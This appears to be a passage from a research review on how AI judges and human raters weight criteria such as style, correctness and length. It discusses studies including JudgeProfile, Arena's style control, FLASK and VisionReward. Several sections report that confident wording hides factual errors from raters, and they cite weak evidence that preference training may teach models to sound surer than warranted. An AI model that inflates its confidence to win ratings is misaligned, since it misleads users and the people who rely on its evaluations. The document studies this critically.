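The size of each effect depends on the values the researchers chose. "Less relevant skills" meant knowing Angular instead of Node.js, both of which are tools for JavaScript programmers. A developer who knew no JavaScript would presumably have lost more than 0.7 points. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with web content writers, the penalty for a skill mismatch was much larger, and they say their choice of skills may partly explain this.

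The effects also depend on the task. In a preliminary test, the model ranked three candidates at a time instead of scoring each alone. Skills became by far the most influential feature, experience and reputation lost weight, and names and degrees gained some. Weights estimated from single scores would have been wrong for the rankings, even with the same model and profiles.

Averages can hide differences between groups too. Having no history on the platform lowered scores by 0.068 points more for candidates with Arabic male names than for those with European male names, while lacking experience lowered them by 0.071 points less. These differences are tiny compared with the main penalties, but a single set of weights for all groups would not show them. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, so other models may weigh the same features differently.

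This kind of experiment measures how the input affects the verdict, so it doesn't separate whether a judge detects a difference from how much weight it gives that difference. The penalty for knowing Angular would be small if the model gave skills little weight, or if it didn't detect that Angular and Node.js do different jobs. Regression on a judge's own criterion judgements can separate these explanations, but it brings back the correlations that the experiment removes.

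### Style Outweighs Substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on judges of chatbot answers. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale from much better to much worse.

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt to require a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. The prompt defined the criteria but gave no weights. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

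| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude from correlations that judges implicitly favour style and completeness, but a correlation doesn't show how much weight a judge gives a criterion. Models that write well also tend to get more things right, so the verdicts of a judge that scored only correctness could still correlate highly with style. Conversely, a judge could give conciseness a fair amount of weight and its verdicts could still show little correlation with it, because short answers are often less complete.

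The definitions of the criteria also overlapped. Style covered varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, while correctness included following any instructions about style and formatting. A halo effect might have raised the correlation for style too.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The score fell by 8% when they made the wording repetitive, 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, 63% when they compressed the answers as much as possible, and 96% when they rewrote them in a sarcastic tone.

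This is better evidence because the researchers chose what to change. Most users would surely rather have a rude answer than a wrong one. But the changes differed greatly in size. In the example that Feuer and colleagues print, the original answer is a long plan for building a chatbot that answers questions from files. The wrong version differs in only one line, which recommends leaving the data in inconsistent formats, while the sarcastic version mocks the user throughout.

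As with the fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini might have missed some of the errors. Checking whether its correctness scores fell along with its overall scores would help to settle this. An error the judge misses does as much harm to people who rely on the benchmark as one it notices but gives too little weight.

Feuer and colleagues also show how a developer who looked only at such a score could miss a loss of knowledge. They took a model that had been through one stage of training and added a second, based on preferences between pairs of answers. The judge's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 18.0 to 40.8. On a collection of older benchmarks with known answers, the model's safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9 and its instruction-following score from 36.6 to 38.5, but its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

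The study covers only one benchmark, and Feuer and colleagues advise against assuming that every benchmark with an AI judge has the same biases.

### Schematic adherence

If a judge really bases its overall verdict on the listed criteria, its scores on those criteria should predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned this idea into a measure called schematic adherence. For comparison i, let oᵢ be the overall score from 1 to 5, and let fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ be the scores on the five criteria. They fit a weighted sum:

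oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + error

They then calculate

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted overall score and ō is the average overall score. If the predictions are perfect, R² is 1. If they are no better than guessing the average every time, it is 0.

A second version of the model adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair of scores. Correctness can then matter more when style is also good, for example. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two versions' R² values.

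The 2025 study used Arena-Hard-Auto again, with the same five criteria and four judges. Two of the judges could reason step by step before answering, and the researchers tested them with and without it. The ranges in the table cover two sets of models that the judges evaluated.

| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
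| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The criterion scores account for about three quarters of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only about a tenth of the variance in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it is run without reasoning. The second figure is surprisingly low, given that each judge gave all six scores in a single answer.

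A low value may occur because the judge uses criteria that aren't on the list, such as length, or because its verdicts are partly random and it would sometimes pick a different winner on a rerun of the same comparison. Running each comparison several times would help tell these causes apart, since an unlisted criterion should have the same effect each time.

The judge may also be following a rule that the regression misses. Adding squared and product terms raised R² by no more than about 0.04 in any regression, so simple interactions between criteria don't seem to explain much. But the prompt for this study told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the question's subject. A judge that did so might weight the criteria differently for programming and poetry, in which case a single set of weights for all 500 questions would predict its verdicts poorly.

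For example, suppose the overall score equals the correctness score on half the questions and the style score on the other half, and that the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best single weighted sum gives each criterion a weight of one half and has an R² of only 0.5, even though anyone who knew the type of question could predict every verdict from the same two scores.

Data processing could also lower the figure. When the researchers' software couldn't extract a score from a judge's answer, it recorded "no preference". If this happened with the overall verdict but not the criterion scores, the regression would include a mismatch that the judge hadn't produced.

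A judge can have high schematic adherence and still use the wrong weights. A judge that always copied its style score into the overall score would have perfect adherence, as would one that formed a single general impression and recorded it as all six scores.

The researchers also ran the same regression after converting the verdicts into overall ratings for each model, as the benchmark normally does, and R² jumped to 0.998. They argue that the conversion hides how inconsistent the verdicts are. Averaging over hundreds of questions would have some of this effect anyway, because random errors tend to cancel out. The 2024 correlation of 0.999 for style also came from whole-benchmark scores, which is another reason to treat it with caution. Models' style scores tracked their overall scores almost perfectly, but the correlation doesn't show how much style mattered in any one verdict.

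*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) used schematic adherence again, but with the same four judges, so it doesn't show whether newer judges follow their criteria more closely.

### Do judges notice the same things?

*JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, tests a much larger and newer group of judges. Cao and colleagues separate how a judge compares two responses on each criterion (perception) from how much each criterion matters to the overall verdict (prioritization). A difference in either could make two judges disagree about the winner.

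Cao and colleagues had 21 openly available models judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. The models ranged in size from 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). Each model picked an overall winner and then compared the responses on 87 criteria, such as verbosity, warmth and factual accuracy. For each criterion, the model chose the response that had more of the quality, not the one it thought was better. They asked each question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and kept an answer only if it was the same both times. This took 182.7 million calls.

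The main analysis excludes the two smallest models, which picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Pairs of the remaining judges agreed on 91.9% of the criterion comparisons when they chose the same overall winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one example comparing two home workout plans, eight judges preferred plan A overall and eleven preferred plan B. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated plan A more insightful.

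Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus" and found a similar pattern in a small study of human raters. If it holds generally, much of the disagreement between judges comes from how they weight the criteria, as someone worried about aspect bias would expect.

But the 85.9% figure depends heavily on dropping inconsistent answers. When two judges picked different winners, both gave a consistent answer in only 22% of the criterion comparisons. Agreement fell to 69.5% when Cao and colleagues used the answers from just one order.

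Cao and colleagues also compared how often judges agreed about criteria with how often they agreed about winners on the same pairs of responses. With one answer per question, the rates were nearly equal, at 76.5% for criteria and 76.7% for winners. When "no consistent difference" counted as a separate answer, judges agreed less about criteria (κ = 0.425) than about winners (κ = 0.491).

The comparison also favours the criteria, because Cao and colleagues collected the overall verdicts with the responses in only one order and so couldn't filter out inconsistent verdicts. Some of the judges that picked different winners might have agreed if the order had been reversed. The finding is best understood as a claim about fairly obvious differences. Two judges usually agree on which response has more of something when each can tell consistently.

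Judges that choose different winners agree least about some of the most important criteria. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed 92.5% of the time about which response was more verbose. They agreed only 68.4% of the time about strategy quality (how well a response approaches the problem), 66.0% about which final answer was more correct, and 64.2% about which response was more factually accurate, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

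Cao and colleagues sorted the 87 criteria by the size of their weights. Agreement averaged 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest weights and 76.8% for the quarter with the largest. Harmfulness was one exception, with 91.5% agreement despite a very large weight.

This pattern is partly to be expected if correctness influences verdicts. Judges that chose the same winner agreed about which final answer was correct 91.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% for judges that chose different winners. Agreement about verbosity was nearly the same in both groups, at 93.5% and 92.5%. So judges that disagree about the winner often also disagree about which answer is right, and changing the weights of the criteria wouldn't fix that.

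### Do judges have different weights?

Cao and colleagues estimated the weights by fitting the logistic formula to each judge's overall verdicts. They also split each judge's data in half and fitted each half separately. The two sets of weights matched closely, with a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 after a standard correction for using half the data. Each judge therefore has a stable pattern of weights, at least on this collection of pairs.

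The weights of different judges were much less alike, with a mean correlation of 0.609. Sampling error explains little of the gap. When Cao and colleagues simulated judges that had the same true weights, the fitted weights had a mean correlation of 0.944.

The fitted weights could also differ because judges perceive the individual criteria differently. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing each judge's criterion judgements with the majority's and fitting the weights again. The judges' weights still differed, with a mean correlation of 0.575 between judges. The new weights predicted a judge's overall verdicts about as well as before, with 82.0% correct compared with 82.2%.

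Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same criteria and agreed on every one. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Different weights could explain this, but the judges might also have disagreed about the size of a difference, or about a criterion on which one of them gave no consistent answer. Requiring at least 40 shared criteria lowered the figure to 7.5%, which suggests that different weights account for less than the full 14.5%. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because the stricter requirement also changes which pairs of responses qualify.

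Perception may matter more than the phrase "hidden consensus" implies. Cao and colleagues replaced either the perceptions or the weights in their models of the other judges with those of one judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The formula predicted 82.2% of verdicts with each judge's own perceptions and weights, 79.9% with Qwen's weights, and 73.9% with Qwen's perceptions. Cao and colleagues warn that the two swaps aren't equally large changes, so the figures can't show which part causes more disagreement. Still, using Qwen's weights lowered the figure by only 2.3 points. Sets of 87 weights that correlate at about 0.6 can evidently produce very similar verdicts, perhaps because many pairs have the same winner under a wide range of weights.

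The study also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts are mostly noise wherever it is used, despite the model's low schematic adherence on Arena-Hard-Auto. Cao and colleagues included what appears to be the same model, and its judgements on the 87 criteria predicted 82.4% of its overall verdicts, about average for the group. That figure isn't directly comparable with an R², and the prompts and response pairs were different too. The low adherence on Arena-Hard-Auto may have been due to the short list of criteria, the format of the answers or the difficulty of the questions.

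### Do newer judges still favour style?

The weights in *JudgeProfile* don't reproduce the result of *Style Outweighs Substance*. The table shows the average absolute weight of selected criteria across the 21 judges. Cao and colleagues scaled the weights so that the average over all 87 criteria is 1. The next column shows how often judges found a consistent difference between the two responses, and the last multiplies the two figures to roughly estimate how much each criterion matters over the whole collection.

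| Criterion | Size of weight | Share of pairs with a consistent difference | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 13% | 0.68 |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 35% | 1.38 |
| Strategy quality | 2.96 | 54% | 1.60 |
| Following instructions | 2.28 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Clarity | 1.56 | 57% | 0.89 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 40% | 0.46 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65% | 0.52 |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 38% | 0.16 |

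Harmfulness has by far the largest weight, but it decides few verdicts because most pairs don't differ in it. Correctness and strategy quality rank well ahead of verbosity and formatting, both in weight and in how many verdicts they decide. Factual accuracy has a surprisingly modest weight, but it overlaps with final-answer correctness, so part of one criterion's influence may have been attributed to the other in the regression.

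The same problem affects style as a whole, which was one broad criterion in the 2024 study but is split across dozens of narrow ones in *JudgeProfile*. The 11 criteria that Cao and colleagues group under correctness have weights totaling about 17.7. The 26 criteria under style, communication and social qualities, which include clarity, warmth and friendliness, total about 21.2. These totals are crude, since they count positive and negative weights alike and include sampling error, but they show that style can matter a great deal even when no single stylistic criterion has a large weight.

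The two studies also tested different judges. The 2024 comparison used four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while *JudgeProfile* includes no models from either company, so the new results can't show whether those companies' judges have changed. Cao and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with wrong and sarcastic answers, which was the stronger half of the 2024 evidence.

Individual judges also vary considerably. With the majority's criterion judgements as input, Gemma-4-31B had its largest positive weight on following instructions. Its predecessor, Gemma-3-27B, put more weight on empathy than on a correct final answer, and Mistral-Small-24B had its largest positive weight on formatting. Replacing one of these judges with another would change the weights behind the score, even if the prompt stayed the same.

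## Do people's overall ratings have the same fault?

ImageReward and other reward models learn from people's overall choices. In July 2026, Arena, which runs a well-known public leaderboard, began ranking AI models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If people's overall ratings give too little weight to accuracy, an evaluator trained on them will tend to do the same. Testing how often the evaluator agrees with people won't reveal the problem, because their ratings have the same fault.

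### How much does a factual error cost?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated the weights behind people's ratings. They collected 900 texts by four language models and by human writers: summaries of news stories, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid online workers rated each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. (ImageReward's annotators, by contrast, had written guidance on which criteria came first.) A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained:

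- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- posing as a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a fact from the story to be summarized
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum:

rating = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

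Each e is 1 if the text contains that kind of error and 0 if it doesn't, so each weight is the number of points that kind of error takes off the rating. They used the lasso, a type of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and sets the weakest ones to zero.

Six of the ten kinds of error received some weight in people's overall ratings. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less.

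The four kinds of error with no weight were also the rarest, and the lasso makes it hard for rare errors to get any weight. In the usual version of the method, with the penalty that Hosking and colleagues chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by more than a full point on the five-point scale to get a nonzero weight. So the zeros don't show that people are indifferent to harmful content. But the penalty can't explain why factual errors got less weight than refusals, because it reduces the weights of rare errors more, and refusals were rarer. The workers marked them in only about 17 texts, compared with about 54 for factual errors.

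The raters may not have minded the factual errors, or may not have noticed them. They earned £0.30 per pair of texts and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than a minute and a half on each pair, which isn't long enough to check many facts.

The labels for factual errors are also unreliable. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, workers scored 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. If they often marked the wrong texts, the regression would underestimate how much a real factual error lowers the overall rating.

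Some of the texts were decoys that a model had written in response to a different prompt. The instructions told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, yet they marked more factual errors in the decoys. Hosking and colleagues suspect that first impressions caused this, which would be another halo effect.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer in a certain style, such as authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. Workers again marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

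| Style the model was told to use | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, as if to a child | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the models had no style instruction, the researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the workers did. The researchers found eleven times as many when the models wrote confidently, and less than twice as many when the models wrote cautiously.

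The large gap in every row is more convincing than the differences between rows. If the researchers divided their 300 examples evenly, they checked about 60 in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two texts. They also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

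But when Hosking and colleagues grouped the texts by how assertive other workers found them, instead of by the instructions, the more assertive texts still received fewer error marks.

These workers had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 per pair, which works out to less than three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error. They also missed errors that need no outside source. For example, in the confident texts, they marked repetition 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the researchers. So access to sources may not be enough if raters lack the time or motivation to read carefully.

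### Do models learn to sound confident?

People gave higher overall ratings to texts they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68, and to texts with more complex language, with a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way, since being good may make an answer sound more assertive. Still, if raters reward confidence itself, training a model on their ratings could teach it to sound surer than it should.

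Their evidence for this comes from comparing two models, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and Cohere's Command 52B. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. Its style also varied more with the instructions. When asked how to make sloe gin, it normally warned that this might be illegal in some places, but when also told to be authoritative, it began "Ah, sloe gin!" and promised to guide the user through the process.

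Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Meta had used this method on Llama 2, but Cohere had also trained Command on people's preference scores in a different way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The models also differed in size and training data, and Llama 2 ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A fair test would train copies of one model with and without the ratings.

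### People who notice the same things and still disagree

Missed errors can't explain every odd-looking weight, because people can agree about what is in two answers and still prefer different ones. Cao and colleagues looked for this in the human part of *JudgeProfile* by showing seven people 21 pairs of responses on which their AI judges had disagreed. Each person chose a winner and then compared the responses on two or three criteria.

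When two people both answered, they agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time (204 of 354 comparisons) and on the criteria 92.8% of the time (942 of 1,015). For comparison, if seven people split 4–3, 43% of the possible pairs among them agree, and if they split 6–1, 71% do.

In one case, someone buying a stand mixer asks whether to get a tilting head or a bowl lift. One reply gives a brief mechanical reason for the bowl lift. The other recommends the tilting head and compares the bowl lift to some of the writer's past jobs and relationships. All seven people found the first reply more concise and the second more vivid and better at storytelling. They split 3–3 on which was better, and one didn't choose. Some wanted a short answer and others enjoyed the story, but nobody seems to have missed anything.

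The sample is far too small and selective to show how common this is, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The 1,015 comparisons come from only seven people and 21 cases. Each person is in 6 of the 21 possible pairs of raters, so one person with unusual tastes could noticeably change the result.

Cao and colleagues also chose their cases in a way that favours the finding. They picked cases where AI judges had split over the winner, so people were more likely to split too. They also picked cases where the differences were easy to inspect, and most of the criteria were things a reader can see on the page, such as humour, warmth and conciseness. The pattern reversed on two extra control cases, where all seven people agreed on the winner but agreement on the criteria was only 84.7%.

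A comparison with the AI judges has a similar problem. Across all 23 cases, the majority of people and the majority of AI judges gave the same answer on 54 of 55 criterion comparisons, but they chose the same winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where people had a majority. People and AI judges seem to see the same qualities but weight them differently, although the AI judges often split 10–11 over the winner, and their majority could easily have gone the other way in those cases.

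The study does show that such cases exist. An evaluator trained on everyone's votes about the stand mixer would have to learn some average of the two groups' tastes, which might match neither.

### Taking style out of the vote

Public leaderboards have tried to separate style from the other reasons people vote for an answer. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site at the time, introduced an adjusted ranking in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

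P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, as in the ordinary version. Each z is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headers, bold phrases or lists, and each γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of the two answers, so an extra 20 tokens (pieces of words) counts for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

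Suppose models A and B are equally strong, A's answers are always three times as long as B's, and the weight on length is 0.6. Then z is 0.5 and γz is 0.3, so A wins 57% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put A ahead, but the adjusted ranking would attribute the whole lead to length and rank them as equal. As with correlated criteria, the regression needs other comparisons to separate strength from length.

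The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most of the leading models of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and the Llama model reached third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. These models are now old, so the changes may be larger or smaller today.

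Arena has kept the adjustment and added to it. It was still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in 2026, when the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public dataset lacked a new Gemini model. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

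In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more corrections, for votes that users cast during ordinary chats. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena also reports the range of ranks each model could have, given the statistical uncertainty, to help readers judge whether one model is really ahead of another.

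Some of these corrections are easy to defend. Hardly anyone thinks an answer is better because it appeared on the left, for example. Correcting for length is harder to defend. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation could make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the adjustment takes away credit that the model deserved. Arena gives the same warning about emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

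Even if the regression measured the effect of length perfectly, removing that effect would still be a choice about what the ranking should reward. It gives length zero weight, whatever voters want. The choice is at least public, and readers can compare the rankings with and without the adjustment.

The adjustment also does not correct for errors that voters miss. If a model states falsehoods confidently in answers of ordinary length and format, any votes it wins that way still count towards its strength.

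### A preference or an unnoticed error?

Suppose people prefer a clear answer with a small mistake to a muddled one with none. Someone who wants a quick overview of the First World War may not care that the date of one battle is off by a day. An evaluator that picks the clear answer has learned what people want, and a developer who calls it biased is disagreeing with its users. But if people chose that answer only because they didn't know the date was wrong, the evaluator has learned to repeat their mistake.

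As with AI judges, the weights alone can't distinguish these cases. On average, an error costs

(chance that the rater notices it) × (points taken off when noticed)

A rater who notices every factual error and takes off 0.4 points for each gives errors the same average weight as one who notices a fifth of them and takes off 2 points for each. The second rater, though, cares five times as much about accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, workers marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate when the models had no style instruction, and at about a tenth when the models wrote confidently. If those ratios roughly reflect the chance of noticing an error, confident wording would halve the second rater's apparent weight on accuracy without changing their preferences.

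The most direct test would be to show raters the errors they missed, with sources, and ask them to rate the answers again. If they keep their original ratings, they care more about something else, but if they change them, the first ratings were mistaken by the raters' own standards. Some raters should also see corrections of trivial slips, since people may lower a rating just because someone points out a flaw.

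Expert raters can help, but their overall ratings alone won't settle the question. A doctor may rate a medical answer lower than a patient does because the doctor spotted an error, or because doctors care more about precision. A better method would be to have experts mark the errors and then let ordinary users decide how much those errors matter. Researchers could also give users more time and sources, but they would need to confirm that people used them.

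Hosking and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. The overall ratings from workers who looked for errors tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's ratings did, as one would expect if people care about errors once they look for them. But the same person supplied both the error marks and the rating, which would raise the correlation anyway. The average ratings also barely changed. The average for human-written texts, in which workers had marked the most factual errors, fell from 3.62 to 3.50, and no model's average changed by more than 0.13.

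There is fairly good evidence that people miss many errors, but little evidence about how much they would care if they noticed them. Both explanations could be true, and how much each matters probably depends on the task. For example, few people would knowingly accept a wrong drug dose in exchange for better prose.

Checking an answer takes time, so someone chatting casually may sensibly skip it, even if they miss an error as a result. Skipping it makes less sense when the rating will train an evaluator, because one unchecked answer can then influence the scores of many others.

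Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of weights that already reflect the missed errors. If developers judge an evaluator by its agreement with those votes, they will mark it down whenever it catches an error that the voters missed and picks the other answer.

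## What do scores by criterion reveal that an overall score does not?

Critics of overall scores also point out that a developer can't tell from one number what to fix. Separate scores help only if they identify a real weakness and acting on it improves the system. A judge that is bad at checking facts may give an accurate chatbot a low score for accuracy. Even if the score is right, the developer's attempted fix may make the answers worse in some other way. Researchers have published many reports of specific weaknesses but far fewer tests of whether acting on them helps.

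### Twelve skills for text

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) splits the quality of a chatbot's answers into 12 skills. Three concern logic: whether the final answer is correct, whether the reasoning is free of contradictions (logical robustness), and whether the reasoning avoids needless steps. The others are factuality, common sense, comprehension, insight, completeness, readability, conciseness, harmlessness and metacognition (knowing what one can and can't answer).

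The researchers collected 1,740 tasks from 122 datasets and had GPT-4 choose the three skills each task most required. When they set no limit on the number of skills, GPT-4 added ones such as readability to nearly every task. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each skill, using a reference answer and a rubric for that skill, and wrote a rationale before giving the score.

The table shows some of the results for three models from 2023. The last row is a plain average of all twelve skill scores.

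| Skill | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.0 | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 3.94 | 3.59 | 2.26 |
| Logical correctness | 3.77 | 3.66 | 2.57 |
| Factuality | 3.90 | 3.88 | 3.37 |
| Completeness | 3.79 | 4.17 | 3.44 |
| Metacognition | 3.77 | 3.98 | 3.45 |
| Readability | 4.86 | 4.82 | 4.65 |
| Average of twelve | 4.10 | 4.12 | 3.46 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude have almost the same average, but GPT-3.5 reasoned more consistently and Claude gave more complete answers. Someone building a logic tutor and someone building a research assistant might reasonably choose different models. (The average gives each skill equal weight, although far more tasks required comprehension than harmlessness.)

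Vicuna's makers trained it on GPT-3.5's answers, and it came close to GPT-3.5 on readability but was far behind on logic. An overall score would show that Vicuna was worse, but not that it had picked up GPT-3.5's style without its reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also compared four sizes of another model, TÜLU, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Logic improved quickly with size, while readability and metacognition improved slowly. So a developer whose model reasons badly might do better with a larger base model than with more copied answers. This advice is sensible, but it comes from comparing finished models, and the study didn't test it by acting on a diagnosis.

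The diagnosis also depends on the judge. When Ye and colleagues used Claude as the judge instead of GPT-4, Vicuna and other open models appeared to have largely closed the gap in logic and factuality, but human graders found the opposite. A developer who relied on Claude's scores would have had a detailed profile that misjudged the main weakness.

Even people struggle to judge some skills consistently. On a sample of 200 tasks, each graded by three people, agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for logical correctness, 0.42 for factuality and 0.09 for readability. GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.90 for logical correctness and 0.22 for readability. The readability figures may be low partly because most models wrote clearly, which left little variation to agree about. Whatever the reason, a developer can learn very little from a small drop in a readability score.

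Splitting a score also leaves less data for each part. For the 89 hardest tasks, scoring three skills per task gives each model at most 267 scores, or about 22 per skill. One or two odd answers can noticeably change an average of 22 scores.

### A checklist for pictures

ImageReward, which learned from people's rankings of pictures, returns a single number. Jiazheng Xu, who led that project, later worked on *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator that shows more of how it reaches its score. To build it, trained annotators first answered about 60 yes-or-no questions on each of 48,000 pictures, which produced 3 million answers. The questions break each criterion into levels. For hands, separate questions ask whether they are perfect, essentially correct, free of obvious errors and free of serious errors.

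The researchers then trained CogVLM2, a model that handles images and text, to answer the questions itself. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the answers.

The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to 44,000 pairs of pictures for which people had chosen a winner. Researchers use the same method to estimate an AI judge's weights, but here the fitted weights produce the score. "Is the image not empty?" has a weight of 0.583, so if two pictures differ only on that question, the regression gives the non-empty one a 64% chance of winning. Perfect hands have a weight of 0.072, which gives the picture that has them a 52% chance.

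The largest weight, 2.354, is on whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for, as judged by a separate model called VQAScore. All the other published weights for pictures add up to about 2.24. Users of ImageReward have no such list of weights to inspect.

Xu and colleagues compared VisionReward with ImageReward and HPSv2, which each give one overall score. The table shows how often each model agreed with people about the winner. For every test except HPDv2, the figures leave out pairs that people called a tie.

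| Test | ImageReward | HPSv2 | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, pictures | 74.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| MonetBench, pictures | 56.5% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, short videos | 72.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| MonetBench, longer videos | 58.4% | 62.5% | 72.1% |

VisionReward beat ImageReward on every test, but the checklist may not be the reason. The two evaluators started from different base models, and Xu and colleagues fitted VisionReward's weights partly on pairs from HPDv2, the dataset where it had its biggest lead on pictures. MonetBench is their own benchmark, and it has at most 500 pairs of pictures, so a lead of three points there could be chance. The large lead on longer videos is real, but ImageReward judges still images and cannot follow movement. The results still suggest that an evaluator can show the parts of its overall score without losing much accuracy.

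Scores for individual criteria can also be wrong. On a test set of 1,209 pictures, VisionReward was right 38% of the time on whether hands avoided obvious errors, and 26% of the time on whether they were essentially correct. Guessing would get about 50%, so reversing every answer to these two questions would have been more accurate. VisionReward was right 90% of the time on whether hands were perfect, but always answering "no" might do equally well if perfect hands are rare in generated pictures.

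Both bad questions have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the overall score, and testing how well that score predicts people's choices would never expose them. They would mislead only someone who used the checklist as intended, to find out what was wrong with the hands. Most of the other answers were much better. On a test that merged neighbouring levels, VisionReward was right about 79–84% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with 62–73% for GPT-4o.

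### Finding the part that failed

A single score for how well a picture matches its prompt can also hide where the mismatch is. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for one wine glass, two bottles of wine and three cans of beer. Human experts checked whether each of the three kinds of object was present and whether the number of each was right. Only the number of cans was wrong. The study averaged such checks into a final score, so this picture would get 5/6, or 0.83. A picture whose only error was an extra wine glass would get the same score.

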